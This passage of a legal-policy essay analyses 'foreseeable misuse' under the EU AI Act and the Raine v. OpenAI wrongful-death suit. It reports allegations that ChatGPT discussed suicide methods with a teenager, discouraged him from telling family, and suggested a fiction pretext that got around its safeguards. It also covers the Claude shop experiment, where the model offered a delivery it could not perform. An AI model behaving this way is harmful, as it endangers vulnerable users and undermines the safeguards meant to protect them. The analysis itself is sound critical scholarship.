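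The Act's definition is close to Guide 51's and mainly adds interaction between systems. It is a little circular, since it defines foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable behaviour. Recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is more helpful and uses the older phrase "readily predictable human behaviour". Neither passage mentions motive. A fraudster and a confused employee can both be foreseeable misusers, so the Act's term does not separate benign cases from malicious ones.

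The duties that mention foreseeable misuse mostly concern high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if the provider intends it for a sensitive use listed in an annex to the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. A chatbot that occasionally answers a question about table salt does not obviously fall into either category.

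Article 9 requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must identify and analyse the foreseeable risks of intended use, then estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and "under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse". The provider must also evaluate risks that come to light after the system is on the market, and adopt risk management measures.

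The measures follow the order in Guide 51. The provider should eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot eliminate, then supply information and, where appropriate, training to deployers. In Schuett's example, the provider of a language model that produces toxic text could first fine-tune the model, then add safety filters, and finally tell users about the problem. When choosing measures, the provider has to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect the deployer to have.

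Article 9 of the AI Act requires measures only for the risks identified under point (a), which covers intended use. Foreseeable misuse is in point (b), so the article, read literally, requires providers to evaluate the risks of misuse but not to act on them. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, by contrast, requires manufacturers to control the risks they have evaluated for both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

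A broader reading of Article 9 seems more convincing. The passage on design requires the provider to reduce risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which includes the misuse clause. Recital 65 also assumes that providers will implement measures against foreseeable misuse, and Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the Act as requiring providers to anticipate it and apply state-of-the-art measures. A provider facing a fine still has a respectable argument on the literal text, and a court would have to settle the matter.

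Two further limits weaken the duty. Under Recital 65, providers should not have to give the system specific additional training to address foreseeable misuse, although they are encouraged to consider it. Additional training is often how an AI model is made safer by design, so this exemption may lead providers to rely on filters and warnings instead. Article 9 also requires providers to test that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, against metrics suited to that purpose, but not to test how it performs under misuse. A system could therefore pass every required test and still fail badly in a use that its provider had predicted.

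Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions that state the intended purpose and describe any known or foreseeable circumstance, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This makes it harder for a provider to list a few permitted uses and leave deployers to discover the risks of other uses.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Their oversight should reduce the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, especially those that remain after other measures. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The Act also expects the provider to help them stay aware of automation bias. The provider therefore has to prepare for what Parasuraman and Riley called misuse by the operator.

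### The 2022 proposal to drop foreseeable misuse

Article 9 nearly lost its misuse clause during negotiations. In 2022, France and then the Czech Republic held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation. Schuett reports that both presidencies proposed deleting the clause on evaluating risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse. They wanted to replace it with a sentence limiting Article 9 to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. They also wanted to remove foreseeable misuse from the passage on residual risk and to drop a duty to tell users about residual risks.

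Schuett concluded that these changes would limit the risks for which providers were responsible. The original clause already excluded unforeseeable misuse, which Schuett thought gave providers legal certainty by confining their responsibility to risks they could control. That exclusion addressed the best reason for a limit, which is that a provider should not have to answer for behaviour it can neither predict nor influence. Deleting the clause would also have released providers from evaluating misuse that they could predict and prevent.

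The final text is a compromise that keeps foreseeable misuse in the evaluation step but adopts the presidencies' limiting sentence as Article 9(3). It no longer mentions misuse in the passage on residual risk, and it drops the duty to communicate residual risks from Article 9. The limiting sentence may matter less than it seems to, because a provider can usually reduce the risk of a benign misuse at least somewhat by changing the design or the instructions. It gives more protection to providers who have tried everything reasonable but whose users still use the system in unintended ways.

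Much then depends on what a provider should foresee. Schuett proposes that a risk is "known" if the provider could have learned of it with reasonable effort, for instance from an entry in an incident database or a widely covered press report. For risks that have not yet occurred, he suggests that providers should search harder the greater the potential harm. These proposals are not binding, but if adopted they would give incident databases some legal weight. Each recorded case of benign misuse would make it harder for later providers to claim that they could not have foreseen the risk. A provider might still overlook a case if a coder had recorded it as the user's fault, which is another reason to give such cases more than one code.

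Schuett points out that the duty to evaluate data gathered after launch covers even unforeseeable misuse once the provider has evidence that people are doing it. An AI company that runs its own chatbot may see such evidence sooner than a medical pump manufacturer, which has to wait for hospitals to report it.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

Article 26 also places duties on deployers of high-risk systems. They must take measures to ensure that staff follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system performs. Deployers that control the input data must ensure that the data are relevant to the system's intended purpose. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. An employer therefore cannot blame departures from the instructions solely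 on careless staff.

The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity from these obligations. Even if ChatGPT were a high-risk system, the man who took bromide would not have broken any rule in Article 26.

Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer can also take on the much heavier duties of a provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. Suppose a bank buys a tool for writing marketing emails, and its personnel department starts using it to rank job applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, so the bank may become the provider of a high-risk system without writing any code. It would then need a risk management system, technical documentation and an assessment that the tool complies with the Act. Asking the tool for legal advice about a loan would probably not trigger the rule, because ordinary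 legal advice to a company isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The original provider sets a system's intended purpose, so it is unclear how much the bank has to do before it has "modified" that purpose. One reading would require a deliberate change, such as new instructions or a reconfigured system. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), an article on the legal blog Data Protection Report, is stricter and lists merely using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose as a way to become a provider. If that is right, a few well-meaning employees could subject their employer to a provider's duties before any manager knew. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

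The rule has a sensible basis, since the bank chose the new purpose and could have tested the tool or forbidden the use. But the bank may know too little about the tool to carry out a provider's duties. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, addressed part of this problem. Under the amended Article 25(2), the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must help the new provider by sharing documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and by giving technical access for testing. Failure to cooperate can now lead to a fine.

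The original provider does not have to give this help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. A software firm could therefore add one sentence to its documents and leave the bank to work out the tool's limitations alone. That is hard on a deployer that acted in good faith, although the sentence would also have warned the bank against making that change.

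### When the purpose is open

The pump manufacturer can list nearly everything nurses will do with a pump, because the pump does one thing. A general-purpose AI system, however, will rank applicants, draft contracts and discuss symptoms for anyone who asks. Almost nothing counts as misuse if the provider describes the system's purpose as helping with text, but if its terms exclude every sensitive topic, a great deal of ordinary use does, including much that the provider sees every day.

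The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a general-purpose system determines its specific use, and therefore defines its intended purpose "in the regulatory sense" and may become a provider. This fits the case of the bank that starts ranking applicants, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which bases the intended purpose on what the provider has communicated.

The European Commission addresses the problem in its draft guidelines, which cover a system's terms of service, usage policy, instructions and advertising. If these materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose will include those uses and it will count as high-risk. The Commission expects this particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

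The European Commission writes that "merely asserting" an exclusion of high-risk uses in the provider's terms is insufficient if its overall presentation, examples or product positioning promotes those uses. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

This would determine who is responsible for the bank's new use of its email tool. If the software firm consistently sold the tool for marketing emails and excluded personnel decisions, the bank changed the tool's purpose and becomes the provider. If the firm advertised it for any task in any department, ranking applicants may have been part of its intended purpose. The firm would then have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start, and the bank would be an ordinary deployer. The bank's staff did the same thing with the same motive in both cases, but they departed from the intended purpose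 only in the first.

The draft makes it harder for makers to define misuse through their documents, because regulators would consider their marketing as well as their stated exclusions. It also blurs the Act's distinction between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The European Commission says the two are distinct, but treats a foreseeable high-risk use as part of the intended purpose if the provider markets the system broadly and doesn't exclude that use.

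The draft guidelines concern only classification as high-risk, so they do not help with everyday benign misuse outside the high-risk categories. Even within those categories, a company that excludes hiring from all its materials and never advertises it may keep its system out of the high-risk category, even if it knows that thousands of customers use the system for hiring. A pump manufacturer in that position would have to consider a redesign. The guidelines would not bind courts, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The compliance firm Secure Privacy reported in *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* that the Commission had extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year.

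AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, make it harder still to define a purpose. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act tacitly assumes that providers can set meaningful bounds on a system at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party has a clear role. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop. Claude gave employees steep discounts when they asked for them, sold metal cubes below cost and at one point proposed to deliver products in person. The employees' requests for discounts look like foreseeable and fairly harmless misuse. The offer of personal delivery is harder to classify, because Claude itself proposed something it could not do, and no user had misused it.

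Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, whereas the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models addresses it extensively. Benign misuse of a general-purpose system seems to get less specific treatment than either high-risk use or attack. A provider that follows the code may have strong defences against users trying to obtain a weapon but no particular plan for handling requests for a diet.

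### Misuse in serious-incident reports

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Neither the article nor this definition mentions misuse, so a provider might think it need not report an incident if the user departed from the instructions.

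By contrast, draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) describes a malfunction as an AI system's failure to perform as intended, or as stated in the technical documentation, "for its intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse". Misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour can all count as malfunctions. The Commission also plays down the distinction between an incident and a malfunction, so a provider would not have to decide whether the system or the user went wrong before reporting.

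Causation can also be indirect. The law firm Freshfields explains that an output can trigger a duty to report if it contributes to harm through a human decision, provided the deployer used the system for its intended purpose or in a reasonably foreseeable way. One of the Commission's examples is a wrong analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis, which must be reported even though the doctor failed to catch the error.

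The draft therefore makes foreseeable misuse of a high-risk system reportable, but apparently not unforeseeable misuse. This is narrower than the OECD's definition of an incident, which covers any use that leads to harm. The provider also makes the first judgement about foreseeability, and it has an incentive to call the misuse unforeseeable. The reference to stated performance may add little in misuse cases, since few providers publish accuracy figures for uses they advise against.

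### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The European Union used the Digital Omnibus to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national supervision were late. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Provision | How it bears on misuse | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3 | Defines intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | 2 February 2025 |
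| Article 4 | Providers and deployers support AI literacy among their staff | 2 February 2025; amended July 2026 |
| New bans in Article 5 | Providers guard against foreseeable misuse for intimate images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 9, 13, 14, 25 and 26, for listed sensitive uses | Risk management, instructions, oversight, change of purpose, deployers' duties | 2 December 2027 |
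| The same articles, for AI in regulated products | As above | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 73 | Reports of serious incidents | 2 August 2026, with little practical effect so far |

The table lists Article 73 with a qualification because the European Union did not include it in the postponement. It has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk have not started, so it is hard to say which providers currently have to report. Another provision exempts most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The most likely reading is that few, if any, providers have to report today.

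A hiring tool launched in 2026 could also remain outside the high-risk rules long after December 2027 if its provider doesn't change the design. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030. The exemption gives providers a reason not to redesign a tool that people keep misusing, although a small safety fix may not be a significant enough change to end it.

Providers also do not yet have an AI counterpart to ISO 14971 that would give them a legal presumption of compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest, including the draft on AI risk management that Data Protection Report gives as an example.

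The literacy duty in Article 4 already applies, and it could help with benign misuse at work because it covers staff who don't know a tool's limits. But the European Union has weakened the duty, which once required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, as far as they could. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a given level.

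The clearest current duty on foreseeable misuse concerns people who mean harm. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned certain AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers other systems if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. For its safeguards to qualify, the provider must take account of foreseeable misuse, including users' attempts to get round them, and correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

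A deployer breaks this ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material, so accidental output is not a breach by the deployer. Whether the provider breaks the ban depends on what it could foresee and what it did in response. A user's bad intent therefore does not remove the provider's duty, and both the user and the provider can be at fault under the same article for one image.

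## A misuse defence in court: Raine v. OpenAI

Product-safety rules set out what a maker must prepare for, while compensation law governs who pays after someone is hurt. In an American court, a company can plead the user's misuse as a defence. OpenAI did so in November 2025 in response to a lawsuit by Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April.

Adam's is a borderline case of benign out-of-scope use. He wished no harm to anyone else, so he was not a malicious misuser, but he did ask about harming himself. Sorting users by intent works badly for a person in a suicidal crisis, whose intention may be a symptom of illness. The case is relevant here because OpenAI used the label of misuse in a legal document, and a court may have to decide how much weight to give it.

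### The family's claims

The Raines sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, their son Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for schoolwork. He asked about geometry, chemistry, Spanish verbs and the Hundred Years' War, as well as universities and the rules for teenage drivers. Late that autumn he wrote that he was lonely and that he felt nothing after the deaths of his dog and his grandmother. By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. The family alleges that from January it discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from letting his family see his distress, and offered to help him write a note. His parents found the conversations on his devices after he died.

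These are allegations, and the family's lawyers chose which messages to quote. OpenAI called the quoted chats selective in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

The Raines make two main complaints, about design and about warnings, and plead each under both strict liability and negligence. A maker can be strictly liable for a defective product however careful it was, but to prove negligence the family has to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

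The design claim concerns GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The family objects to its stored memory of personal details, its humanlike expressions of sympathy and its habit of agreeing with users, which they say fostered dependence. They also object to changes in OpenAI's written instructions for its models. From July 2022, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to decline requests for self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced those instructions with a document called the Model Spec. In conversations about mental health, the model was now supposed to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". A February 2025 revision left self-harm off the list of disallowed content and classed it as a risky situation requiring extra care, but still forbade the model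 to encourage or enable it.

The family describes this as the removal of a rule against any discussion of suicide, which seems to overstate the old rule. As quoted in the complaint, it covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, and a teenager who writes that life feels meaningless is not obviously asking for that. The family has a stronger argument that OpenAI had alternatives, since ChatGPT already refused outright to reproduce copyrighted books and OpenAI therefore knew how to make it refuse. In September 2025, a group of clinicians recommended a response between a bare refusal and an open-ended conversation. They wrote that whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT should state that it is not human, urge the user to contact someone they trust, and give American users the number of the 988 crisis line.

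The warning claim is that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that users could become dependent and that its safeguards weakened in long conversations, but did not tell teenagers or their parents. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI said that some safeguards might not take effect in longer conversations (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The complaint also cites test results from the documentation for a later model, GPT-5, which show that GPT-4o scored 100 percent on handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-message tests but 73.5 percent in conversations of several turns, which were much closer to Adam's use.

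### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* lists a general denial and several defences, including lack of causation, comparative fault, misuse and Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for content that others supply. In the sentence that drew most attention, which Futurism quoted in full, OpenAI attributes the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT".

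The sentence begins "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", a condition that press accounts often dropped. It also says that the teenager's use caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part". Defence lawyers commonly plead every alternative at this stage because a defendant can lose a defence it leaves out. OpenAI was therefore preserving an argument as much as judging a dead teenager, although his family could hardly be expected to read it that way.

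OpenAI based its charge of misuse partly on its terms of use. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms*, the terms require users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and prohibit both use for suicide or self-harm and bypassing protective measures. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also cited a clause against treating the output as the only source of truth.

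The rest of OpenAI's answer concerned Adam's history. OpenAI said he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT, and had found information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI service. It said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. According to MLex's summary of the filing, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), he also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people close to him. OpenAI said that, by his account, they had ignored him.

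Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told reporters that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

### How American courts treat misuse

Most American product-liability law is state law, much of it made by judges. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises it in Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Under the 1965 section on product sellers in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, sellers are strictly liable for injuries from unreasonably dangerous defects but not for injuries from abnormal handling. Its examples of abnormal handling include knocking a bottled drink against a radiator to remove the cap. But a seller with reason to expect danger from a particular use may have to warn about it.

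Under the 1998 Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it leaves the product not reasonably safe. Makers do not have to guard against every conceivable abuse. A user's misuse can affect whether the product was defective, whether the defect caused the injury, and how a court divides responsibility.

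Courts have long refused to let makers define these duties by a product's intended purpose alone. In Larsen v. General Motors (1968), a head-on collision drove the steering column of a Chevrolet Corvair into the driver's head. General Motors argued that a car's intended purpose does not include collisions. The federal appeals court reasoned that although people don't buy cars to crash them, crashes are a frequent and inevitable part of driving, so the maker must take reasonable care to limit the injuries.

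Larsen was driving normally. LeBouef v. Goodyear (1980) is a harder case because the driver had been drinking and was travelling at more than 100 miles per hour on tyres that were unsafe above 85. The tread came off and he was killed. He had behaved badly, but Ford could have predicted that some drivers would. The appeals court still held Ford liable because it had marketed the car for its performance and had not adequately warned buyers that the tyres could not match it.

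Under California law, which governs the Raine case, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, a maker whose design caused an injury has had to prove since Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978) that the benefits outweighed the risks. For a misuse defence, California's standard jury instruction requires the maker to prove that the misuse was so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm.

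Foreseeable misuse therefore seldom defeats a claim, but it can reduce the award through comparative fault, under which a jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility. California's Supreme Court extended this to strict product liability in Daly v. General Motors (1978). The driver in that case was not wearing a seat belt and died after he was thrown from his car in a crash, and there was evidence that he had been drinking. The court held that a driver's own fault could reduce the award even if the car's door latch was defective.

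If a jury values a family's loss at $10 million and assigns 70 percent of the fault to the company and 30 percent to the person who died, the family receives $7 million. If the jury instead assigns 45 percent to the company and 55 percent to the person who died, the family receives $4.5 million in California, which allows recovery at any share of fault, but nothing in the many states that bar recovery when the person who died was more than half at fault.

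A defendant in California can also reduce what it owes by blaming other people, because each defendant owes only its own share of non-economic damages, such as loss of companionship. If these damages total $8 million and the jury shifts fault to relatives or a school, reducing the company's share from 70 to 60 percent, the company owes $4.8 million of them instead of $5.6 million. OpenAI's remarks about people who did not respond to Adam may have been meant to explain his death, but they could also reduce the damages it owes.

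Juries split fault in AI cases, as one in Miami did in 2025 when it assigned Tesla a third of the blame for a fatal Autopilot crash. California juries judge a minor by what a reasonably careful person of the same age, intelligence, knowledge and experience would have done, and a jury might be reluctant to assign much fault to Adam, a suicidal 16-year-old.

### The defence against the facts

"Unauthorized use" is the best-supported phrase in OpenAI's answer, since Adam broke the terms if he sought information to end his life. But it is doubtful that the breach carries much legal weight. Under the Restatement (Third), a seller's disclaimers don't defeat an otherwise valid claim for personal injury, and California lets minors, or their heirs if they die, withdraw from most contracts. OpenAI can still offer the terms as evidence that it warned users, but few people read terms of service, and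 safety engineers rank even a good warning below a safer design.

Under the ban on use for suicide, a user who becomes suicidal and says so has arguably moved from a permitted use to a prohibited one, even though OpenAI's instructions require the model to respond by listening and offering crisis resources. OpenAI presumably wrote the ban to deter dangerous requests, not to keep distressed users quiet. But a definition of misuse based on the ban would include these users, whom the safeguards exist to protect.

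The term "unintended use" does not distinguish what Adam did from what ChatGPT produced. OpenAI intended its model to converse with people in distress, and described how in the Model Spec, but did not intend the model to enable self-harm. If the family has quoted the transcripts fairly, the model departed from OpenAI's instructions at least as seriously as Adam departed from the company's terms of use, and "unintended output" would better describe the dangerous part of the conversations.

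It is hard to see how a use can be unforeseeable when the maker trains a model to respond to it. OpenAI had written rules for conversations about suicide since 2022. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, its moderation software scored every message and image Adam sent, and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. More than half of the flags had a confidence of 50 percent or less, but 23 were above 90 percent. The number of flagged messages per week rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April 2025. The complaint also quotes Altman as saying that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet".

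In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had over 800 million weekly users, so the estimate implies about 1.2 million people. It came six months after Adam's death and does not prove what OpenAI knew while he was alive. It also counts people who showed signs of planning, whether or not they asked for help with it. But the number of such users is unlikely to have been negligible in spring 2025, and OpenAI already had software that could have measured it.

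OpenAI could argue more narrowly that it expected suicidal users but could not have foreseen one who would disguise his purpose and carry on after more than 100 referrals to help. That is a better argument, but courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted the exact sequence of events. Rare behaviour is also easier to foresee among 800 million weekly users, where something that happens to one in a million happens 800 times a week. OpenAI's ban on bypassing safeguards suggests that it expected people to try.

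"Misuse" and "improper use" are conclusions that OpenAI wants the court to draw from its other descriptions of Adam Raine's use, and they add no facts. His use was probably unauthorised and almost certainly foreseeable, and under California law foreseeability matters more than authorisation.

### Causation and circumvention

OpenAI has a stronger argument when it disputes causation. If Adam had been suicidal for years and had other sources of information, he might have died without ChatGPT, and there is no way to find out. Altman estimated in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. One would expect a number like this for any product that a large part of the population uses, whatever the product does. The estimate supports the family's argument that the harm was foreseeable, because it shows that such conversations are common,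 but it is not evidence that the conversations cause deaths.

American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), California's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI could argue that it should owe no greater duty than the pastors did, since a chatbot isn't a therapist either.

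The comparison with Nally is limited because that case concerned a failure to prevent a death, while the Raines allege that ChatGPT actively contributed to one. Under California law, the family must show that the defect was a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the only one. A defendant is also generally responsible for the harm it causes even if the injured person was already vulnerable. Adam's earlier illness would therefore not excuse OpenAI if ChatGPT made it worse, though it could persuade a jury that ChatGPT made little difference.

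The 100 referrals can support either side. They are good evidence that the safeguards worked at least part of the time, but they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected a serious risk and the conversations continued anyway. The family counts 1,275 mentions of suicide in ChatGPT's messages, but this total isn't comparable with OpenAI's count of referrals. A jury would need the transcripts to see what ChatGPT wrote at the moments that mattered.

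The Decoder reports that OpenAI's lawyers argue Adam circumvented the warnings by repeatedly disguising his intentions, for instance by saying that he was developing a fictional character. If he did so convincingly, a careful human adviser might also have been deceived. However, the New York Times reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT had given him the idea for this disguise by offering to discuss suicide for writing purposes. The family also alleges that he stated his intentions openly at other times and uploaded photographs of his injuries, which the software recognised. The final image he sent scored zero for self-harm risk, which looks like a failure of the software, since the complaint mentions no disguise at that point.

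When a pretext defeats a safeguard, the safeguard's design is part of the problem, as it is when a nurse tapes open the clip on a pump. A better safeguard for OpenAI would take months of conversation into account before treating a question as being about fiction.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

The strict-liability claims depend on ChatGPT being a product. *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen's ChatGPT Use*, an article on a law firm's site, calls this a central issue in the case. The Restatement (Third) defines products as tangible personal property, but also includes other things that people distribute and use in a sufficiently similar way. Courts have often declined to treat the ideas in a book as a product, since that could make authors strictly liable for their readers' injuries. A chatbot's replies resemble the ideas in a book, but its memory, age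 checks and moderation software look more like parts of a machine.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind judges in California. If the Raines failed to establish that ChatGPT is a product, they could still pursue negligence, which does not require it to be one.

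The Raine case is now coordinated with other suits against OpenAI. According to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition in February 2026 to coordinate 12 suits and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge. His *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) is titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but he decided only that the cases shared enough questions to be handled together, not whether ChatGPT is a product. The Raine case was still pending in early December 2026, apparently without a ruling on that question or on the misuse defence.

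### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, limit how the teenager uses ChatGPT and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The *First Amended Complaint* calls the controls superficial because parents have to find them and switch them on, and cites a journalist who bypassed them in minutes. The family also says the controls don't alert parents when a child discusses suicide, while OpenAI says parents receive safety notifications. Both could be partly right if the system sends alerts only in cases it classifies as most serious.

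In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behaviour and account details, and applying teenage protections when the estimate was uncertain. This addresses a weakness in its defence, because a term requiring parental consent does little if the company makes no effort to learn who is a child. According to the family, ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and added a set of features called ChatGPT for Teens in August.

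OpenAI also changed how its models respond in a crisis. In October 2025, it reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 percent of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were hard, so the failure rate in everyday use should be well below 9 percent. But more than a million users a week talk to its models about suicide, so even a low rate could affect many people. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, the setting in which GPT-4o had done worst. OpenAI also planned to let adults name a trusted contact for the system to notify.

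The Raines can make some use of these changes in court. California does not let plaintiffs use repairs made after an injury to prove negligence, because that might discourage repairs. But in Ault v. International Harvester (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability, reasoning that a mass producer already has enough incentive to fix a dangerous product. If ChatGPT is a product, the Raines could therefore offer the age estimates and longer tests as evidence that a safer design was feasible. OpenAI would answer that methods available in 2026 may not have been ready in 2024.

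### The state lawsuits of 2026

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Gold's *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it's unsafe for children* reports that the state pleaded negligence and product liability as well as deceptive trade practices.

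On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits in their own state courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states say that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also say that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and uses flattery and imitated emotion to build dependence. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want civil penalties, damages, and court orders to change how ChatGPT operates.

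A misuse defence is less useful against a state's claim of deception. The Raines have to link a defect to Adam's death, whereas a state mainly has to show that OpenAI misled consumers, and can often obtain penalties without proving that anyone was injured. How Adam or anyone else used the product therefore matters less than what OpenAI told people beforehand. The defence could even help the states, because if OpenAI regards a teenager's confiding in ChatGPT about suicide as misuse, a state can ask how clearly the company explained this to parents while promoting the product as safe.

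The states still have to prove that particular statements were misleading, and OpenAI can point to its terms and to its published admission about long conversations. OpenAI has replied publicly that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The same article reports dozens of private suits against the company and one by British Columbia, filed in September. Bernard and Hendrix add that four more private suits, filed in San Francisco on the same day as the states', will probably join the coordinated California cases.

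### The EU directive and the AI LEAD Act

In Europe, a family in the Raines' position would soon find it easier to begin a product liability claim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, which is still an open question in California. It allows compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market from that date. Older products stay under a directive from 1985.

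Courts applying the directive must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when they decide whether it was defective. The preamble says this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and mentions the foreseeable behaviour of children. This standard is narrower than the AI Act's definition of foreseeable misuse, which can include fraud. A distressed teenager's reliance on a chatbot probably counts as foreseeable under both.

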